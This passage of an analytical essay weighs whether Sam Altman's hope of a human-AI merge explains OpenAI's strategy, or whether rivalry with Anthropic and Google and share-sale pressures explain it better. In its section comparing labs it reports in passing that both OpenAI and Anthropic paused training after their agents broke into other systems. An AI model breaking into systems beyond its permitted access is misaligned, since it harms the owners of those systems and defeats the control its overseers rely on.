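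The fullest account of the meeting is 龙's article *Altman提出AI发展的三条“终局之路”* on the Chinese financial site 华尔街见闻. Altman reportedly told staff that OpenAI would have to decide within a year which option to push for. He said that the agency and the merged labs would both require companies or governments to coordinate on a large scale, and that in the meantime OpenAI must not lose ground to its competitors.

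The remark is almost exactly what rivalry predicts. Altman wanted limits that applied to everyone, and he wanted OpenAI to keep up until they were in place. But the remark reached the public as a paraphrase from two unnamed people, which limits its value as evidence. It also fits a financial motive, because OpenAI was preparing to sell shares and would lose customers and investors if it fell behind.

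A month earlier, Altman had sounded different in public. Kanchwala, in *'We Are Unapologetically On Team Humanity'*, quotes him as writing that "no amount of American competitive pressure should justify recklessness". He also wrote that companies need not wait for new laws before they start to earn the public's confidence. But he had also written that pacing did not mean stopping. A company can accept some delay for safety while still refusing to let a rival get far ahead, so his earlier and later statements are compatible, though his critics may see them as another case of telling each audience what it wants to hear. The statements leave open how much of a competitive disadvantage OpenAI would accept for the sake of caution.

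Some employees thought Altman's description of the dominant firm was a veiled criticism of Anthropic. According to the report, some also privately doubted OpenAI's commitment to safety after it dismissed three safety researchers for improperly sharing information with outside organisations. OpenAI might have dismissed them to keep secrets from competitors or because its leaders disliked scrutiny, but the report doesn't show which.

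The three endgames did not include a merge of humans and AI, and the only merger on the list was between companies. Altman was describing proposals the industry had discussed, so he could have left out a hope he still held privately. But if he thought a merge was humanity's best protection and should guide OpenAI's strategy, a meeting about how superintelligence might safely arrive was a natural time to mention it.

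### Did other labs behave differently?

Anthropic has behaved much like OpenAI, although Amodei, unlike Altman, is not known for promoting a merge. Both companies paused some training after their agents broke into other systems, and both have filed to sell shares. Semafor reports that Amodei and the head of Google DeepMind both said in 2026 that a slower pace would be safer but that they could not slow down alone. In June, Anthropic proposed a temporary halt, but only if no competitor used it to get ahead, according to The Star's *OpenAI, Anthropic warn of AI dangers* (2026). Fortune (2026) reports that some observers suspected Anthropic of stirring up hype before its share sale. In early September, Anthropic briefly seemed the less cautious of the two. Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026) reports that Anthropic, which was close to publishing its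 prospectus, advertised 85% fewer safety interventions on medical and biological questions, while OpenAI, which was further from a listing, warned that Astra's safeguards might interrupt legitimate work. Commercial pressure could explain this difference, though Anthropic may simply have made its filters more accurate. Rivalry can also raise standards, as when Anthropic promised that month to let in outside evaluators and Altman quickly said OpenAI would do the same (Constantin, *Sam Altman backs Dario Amodei's call to slow down*, 2026). If leaders with different hopes for humanity act this similarly in the same market, their conduct probably owes more to the market than to those hopes.

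### The case that the belief matters

The best argument that the merge belief helps explain OpenAI's conduct is that it affected a bigger decision than any in the table. Altman wrote in February 2015 that superhuman AI was probably the greatest threat to humanity, and ten months later he helped announce OpenAI, a laboratory that would try to build advanced AI. To do that, he needed to believe that superhuman AI was coming anyway and that people could survive it.

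Altman's merge argument holds that nobody can stop superhuman AI, but that people can survive its arrival by becoming part of something greater. He had already described a merge as the most optimistic outcome in March 2015, before OpenAI had a product, an investor or a rival chatbot, so he did not invent the idea to sell ChatGPT.

The belief could also have shaped later decisions without anyone mentioning it. If Altman still counts friendship with a chatbot as a kind of merge, then by that logic each person who comes to rely on ChatGPT brings humans and AI a little closer together, and selling the product helps make superintelligence safe. Leike saw a conflict between products and safety, but a chief executive with this view might sincerely have seen much less of one. He could have cared about safety as much as Leike did and still given Leike's team fewer chips.

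Dean Ball, who defended the merge in his newsletter, signed the July statement as OpenAI's head of strategic futures. His position is a small sign that people with ideas similar to Altman's have influence at the company. But Ball is better known for his work on AI policy, which is reason enough to hire him, and one appointment is weak evidence of what the company believes.

This argument is hard to test because it concerns what seemed natural to Altman, not the reasons he gave. Some of his later remarks also count against it. In 2025 he described social media feeds as misaligned AI, so he no longer treated closeness to a machine as good in itself. By November 2026 he worried that people might lose control of even a perfectly aligned AI, which does not fit with a belief that heavy chatbot use was making people safe.

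### The case that the belief is decoration

Sceptics can argue that OpenAI would have faced much the same pressures if Altman had never thought about merging. Merge Labs might not exist, but OpenAI would still have needed billions of dollars for chips and had to compete with Google and later Anthropic. Murati and McGrew would have faced the same requests for compute from the Superalignment team, and nobody has suggested that they refused those requests because they expected to merge with a machine.

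Even OpenAI's founding can be explained without the merge. In May 2015 Altman emailed Musk that he had been thinking about whether anyone could stop humanity from developing AI, and that the answer was almost certainly no. If it was going to happen anyway, he wrote, it would be good for someone other than Google to do it first. His belief that AI was inevitable and his rivalry with Google were reason enough to start a laboratory, and the email, which later became evidence in Musk's lawsuit, does not mention a merge.

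Hopes other than merging could also have made superintelligence seem survivable. OpenAI's researchers put theirs in alignment, and Altman himself has relied at different times on regulation, wide access and limits on AI's lead over people. Amodei runs a competing laboratory on the hope that careful developers can make AI safe. In all these cases, the belief that someone will build superhuman AI whatever happens explains much of the conduct, and people across the industry hold that belief. Altman's conclusion that humans should merge with the machines sets him apart, but it seems to have affected what OpenAI does less than his other views have.

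Altman's belief in a merge could have influenced OpenAI even if the company doesn't mention it. People seldom state their background assumptions, and a company preparing to sell shares has good reasons not to talk about uploading minds. Better evidence of influence would be a choice that money and rivalry cannot explain, such as giving Merge Labs a noticeable share of OpenAI's scarce compute, or arguing for a higher limit on AI because some people had brain implants. OpenAI has done neither so far.
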